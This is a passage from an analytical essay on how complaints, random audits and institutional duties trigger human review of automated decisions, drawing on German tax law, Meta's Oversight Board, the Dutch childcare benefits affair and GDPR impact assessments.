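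The two triggers also mostly lead to review of different cases. Of the 230 people still wrongly refused, 200 had cases that overseers never looked at, and 30 had cases that overseers looked at without noticing the mistake. If both groups ask for review equally often, about 24 of the 28 successful requests reveal errors in cases that were never flagged. The other four reveal errors that a reviewer had confirmed. Those four requests need a different reviewer, and the letters to these people should not suggest that asking is pointless because an official has already approved the decision.

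The assumption that every justified request succeeds is optimistic. If reviewers recognise only 70% of them, requests correct 19 errors and the total number corrected falls to 145.

### German tax assessments

Germany's Fiscal Code combines all of these triggers in one procedure. Section 155(4), part of a reform that took effect in 2017, lets tax offices issue assessments entirely by software unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Such a reason can arise in several ways.

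Section 88(5) permits the tax authorities to use risk management systems, which pick out returns that need closer examination, and sets minimum requirements for them:

- The system must select a sufficient number of returns at random for officials to examine in full.
- Officials must examine the returns the system flags.
- Officials must be able to choose returns for full examination themselves.
- The authorities must check regularly whether the system is achieving its aims.

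Taxpayers can separately prompt human review. Under section 150(7), a return that could lead to a fully automated assessment must have a field where taxpayers can enter anything they think calls for handling by an official. Under section 155(4), an entry in that field is a reason for human handling. Code 500 on the 2026 forms gives taxpayers a simple way to request it.

Suppose a taxpayer has deducted the cost of a course that might count as either professional training or a hobby. The figures add up and resemble last year's, so the software detects nothing unusual. The taxpayer uses the field to explain the doubt, and an official considers it before the tax office issues the assessment.

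The field is also useful when someone else supplied the wrong data. Employers, insurers and other bodies send figures directly to the tax authorities, and section 150(7) treats these as the taxpayer's own unless the taxpayer enters something different. Someone whose employer has reported a bonus twice can use the return to dispute the figure before it produces a tax bill.

Taxpayers who notice a mistake only when the assessment arrives normally have one month to object. The tax office must then examine the whole case again. It may raise the tax, but it must first warn the taxpayer, who can then withdraw the objection. The warning protects people who object in good faith, though the possibility of a higher bill may still discourage some of them.

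Each trigger covers a weakness of the others. Few taxpayers will use the field to report a deduction the software has wrongly allowed, but a risk flag or the random draw may find it. The random draw also shows how much tax the flags miss. An official who has noticed something odd about a local firm's returns can start a review even if the system has not flagged them.

The statute does not specify amounts. "Sufficient" could mean one return in 50 or one in 5,000, and outsiders cannot easily tell which, because section 88(5) forbids publishing details of the risk systems where that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. The secrecy has a good reason, since people who knew a threshold would know how much they could safely overclaim. But it also prevents a taxpayer whom the system flags every year from finding out why.

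### How Meta's Oversight Board chooses cases

Unlike a tax office, which examines every objection, Meta's Oversight Board can take only a tiny share of the cases people bring to it. Meta set up the Board in 2020 to rule on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram. Users can appeal once they have exhausted Meta's own complaints procedure, and Meta can refer cases itself. By the end of 2021 the Board had received more than a million appeals and issued 20 decisions, roughly one for every 50,000 appeals.

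Staff prepare a shortlist, and a committee of Board members chooses from it. With so few places, the committee looks for cases that can guide many later decisions, rather than the users who suffered most or the decisions most likely to be wrong. An appeal about a common type of removal may therefore have a better chance than a more serious but unusual one. This makes sense for a body that can influence rules, but it is a very poor way to give a million people a remedy.

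Shortlisting alone can get a decision changed. In 2021 Meta reviewed 130 shortlisted cases again and concluded that it had been wrong in 51 of them (39%). This shows that the cases were worth reviewing again and that Meta's ordinary procedure had not provided a good second review. The 39% is not Meta's overall error rate, because the Board looks for difficult cases.

The company's referrals bring in cases that users' appeals would have missed. In January 2021 Meta, then called Facebook, referred its indefinite suspension of Donald Trump to the Oversight Board. Users could then appeal only over removed posts, not suspended accounts. That May, the Board upheld the restriction but rejected the indefinite penalty, and gave the company six months to decide on a proper one. A few weeks before that decision, the Board had begun to accept users' appeals about posts Meta had left up, as well as posts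 it had removed.

A company that refers cases also decides what to leave out. When Facebook referred the Trump case, it did not mention cross-check, a programme that gave extra review to posts by prominent users. In October 2021, after press reports about it, the Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. Referrals are useful for questions the company wants answered, but users and journalists have to raise the questions that would embarrass it.

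### When one complaint should reopen many cases

The Board's ruling on a cartoon about police violence in Colombia shows how appeals can succeed without stopping the error. Meta had added the image to a bank that its software uses to find and remove matching posts automatically. Of the users whose posts it removed, 215 appealed, and 98% of them won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up one user's case, so the software kept removing posts that reviewers then restored. In 2022 the Board recommended that Meta reassess any image in its banks that attracts many successful appeals.

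To follow a rule like that, a benefits agency has to record why each successful request succeeded. Some causes affect only one person, such as a payslip lost in the post, while others could affect anyone whose case passed through the same part of the system. Suppose that in the invented agency, seven of the 28 successful requests came from people whose wages a payroll feed had assigned to the wrong month. If 12% of the people affected ask for review, a rough estimate is that the fault caused 58 wrong refusals (7 ÷ 0.12), though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 120.

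The agency can then search for every decision that used the feed. If staff find and correct the other 51 wrong refusals, total corrections rise from 154 to about 205, a bigger gain than doubling the request rate would bring. Staff may also find wrong grants, because wages recorded in the wrong month make some people look poorer than they were.

The number of successful requests needed to start such a search depends on the cause. One is enough if it proves a fault in a shared data feed. If the cause is less certain, three or four similar reversals in a few months would be a reasonable signal, and staff could reopen a small sample of similar cases first. The agency can then use the threshold formula for single cases to decide whether to reopen the rest. With the costs used there, reopening them is worthwhile if more than about 7% are wrong.

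A search can also lead to a permanent change in which cases staff see. In one of its first decisions, in January 2021, the Board considered a user's appeal over an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms that Meta's software had removed for nudity. Meta had already restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway, and recommended that Meta continually check a random sample of automated removals. In response to the case, Meta also improved the software's recognition of text about breast cancer. Over 30 days in early 2023, the improved software sent human reviewers about 2,500 posts that it would previously have removed by itself, without anyone having to request a review.

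German tax law has another method for disputes about the rules themselves. While a top court is considering whether a tax provision is constitutional, tax offices can make assessments provisional on that point. If the court strikes the provision down, they can correct those assessments even for people who never objected. An agency could do the same with a disputed automated rule if it marked the decisions the rule affects and kept them open until a challenge to the rule is settled.

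### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents, an ombudsman and an official all warned about how the Dutch tax administration handled childcare benefit, but it still did not re-examine similar cases for years. The administration pays the benefit in advance and can later reclaim it. For years it demanded back the entire amount when paperwork was missing or when parents could not prove that they had paid their small share of the costs. Many families ended up with debts of tens of thousands of euros, and officials treated many of them as fraudsters.

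From 2013, a risk model scored applications and officials checked those with the highest scores, which is how some of the parents came under scrutiny. The model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported that the officials did not learn why an application had scored high. In the 1984 paper's terms, the agency had a police patrol, but it looked for overpayments and checked some families much more than others.

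The best-documented group was about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. The tax administration stopped their benefits in 2014 without establishing that each family had done anything wrong. Parents objected and went to court. In March 2017 a legal adviser inside the administration wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but managers did not follow the advice. The national ombudsman also called for compensation that August. An advisory committee did not support the families until late 2019, and its first report dealt only with their group.

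The cartoon rule would probably not have caught the Dutch failure, because it depends on people winning their appeals. Until October 2019 the highest Dutch administrative court accepted that the law required parents to repay everything, so a parent with an excellent grievance could lose. A human reviewer who applied the same law to the same file would reach the same result, however careful the review. In Michigan, people won their appeals against MiDAS and the agency ignored the pattern, but many Dutch parents did not win, so their reversal rate could not have revealed the problem.

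An agency therefore also needs to respond when many similar requests fail, especially when the consequences are severe. Hundreds of parents had used the same childminding agency and faced ruinous debts, which was reason to re-examine the policy, whatever the courts had ruled in each case. Someone outside the unit that made the decisions should carry out the re-examination, because the people who designed an anti-fraud campaign are badly placed to conclude that it was a mistake. The adviser's memo suggests that staff should also be able to bypass their own managers to raise such a warning.

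A parliamentary inquiry called the treatment of the parents an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The compensation scheme has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Most of the harm came from a harsh rule and how people applied it, and the risk model was only one part of the system. The affair is therefore strong evidence about what individual complaints can and cannot change, though weak evidence about the accuracy of software.

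### A duty of the organisation or a right of the person

Lazcoz and de Hert conclude that review should be mainly the controller's duty. They argue that relying on individuals to contest decisions assumes they have enough power to do so effectively, which the evidence does not support. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, the controller must comply with the rules and be able to prove it. If it relies on human reviewers, it should therefore be able to show what they contribute.

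Their main tool is the data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 of the GDPR requires before an organisation starts certain kinds of risky processing. These include significant decisions based on a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people. Unlike the safeguards in Article 22(3), this duty applies even if an employee takes a real part in each decision.

Lazcoz and de Hert would use the assessment to test the reviewers in stages. Before the system starts, the controller records how much humans take part, when, and with what authority and competence. Once the system is running, the controller studies the reviewers' behaviour across many cases, because a reviewer's automation bias cannot be identified from a single decision. It also looks at incentives, such as whether a proper review costs more than the organisation thinks the decision is worth. If the reviewers contribute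 nothing, the controller has to try a different division of work. If no division works, the decisions count as solely automated.

In the invented agency, a good assessment would show that 320 of the 500 errors never reach overseers, and that overseers miss 30% of those that do. Requests alone would reveal neither figure. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, wants assessments to also cover the reviewers' own attributes, including their knowledge, competence and "moral character". Planted errors can test competence, but it is hard to see how an organisation would test character without inviting favouritism.

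The weakness of this approach is that organisations assess themselves. A regulator can ask to see the result, but the GDPR does not require the organisation to publish it, and the organisation must seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate". Levitina warns of "compliance washing", in which an organisation satisfies the rules on paper without protecting anyone. The Dutch tax administration had an internal memo with the right conclusion, but the parents had no way to make the administration act on it.

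Individuals can enforce a right to human intervention, and the right has a purpose besides correcting errors. Lazcoz and de Hert quote the European Commission, which wrote in 1990 that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that institutions should not base decisions on a person's "data shadow" alone. On this view, review was worthwhile even for the 51 people who asked for it and lost, because someone listened to their account and had to answer it.

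The right also changes what the reviewer knows. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, a reviewer who intervenes on request should consider any additional information the person provides. The guidelines do not say this about a human who takes part before the decision is made. The affected person can supply a fact missing from their file, which an impact assessment can't do even if it establishes that reviewers read files well.

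Even if people should be heard for the sake of their dignity, the organisation's duty is still necessary, because being heard by someone who never changes anything is hardly better than not being heard. Few people are heard if they have to request it after the decision. In the example, 1,930 people remain refused after the overseers have finished, and 79 of them ask for review, so the other 1,851 have no say. Anyone who values voice for its own sake should therefore want applicants to have an easy chance to explain themselves before the decision, as German taxpayers do, even if this doesn't lead to many more corrections.
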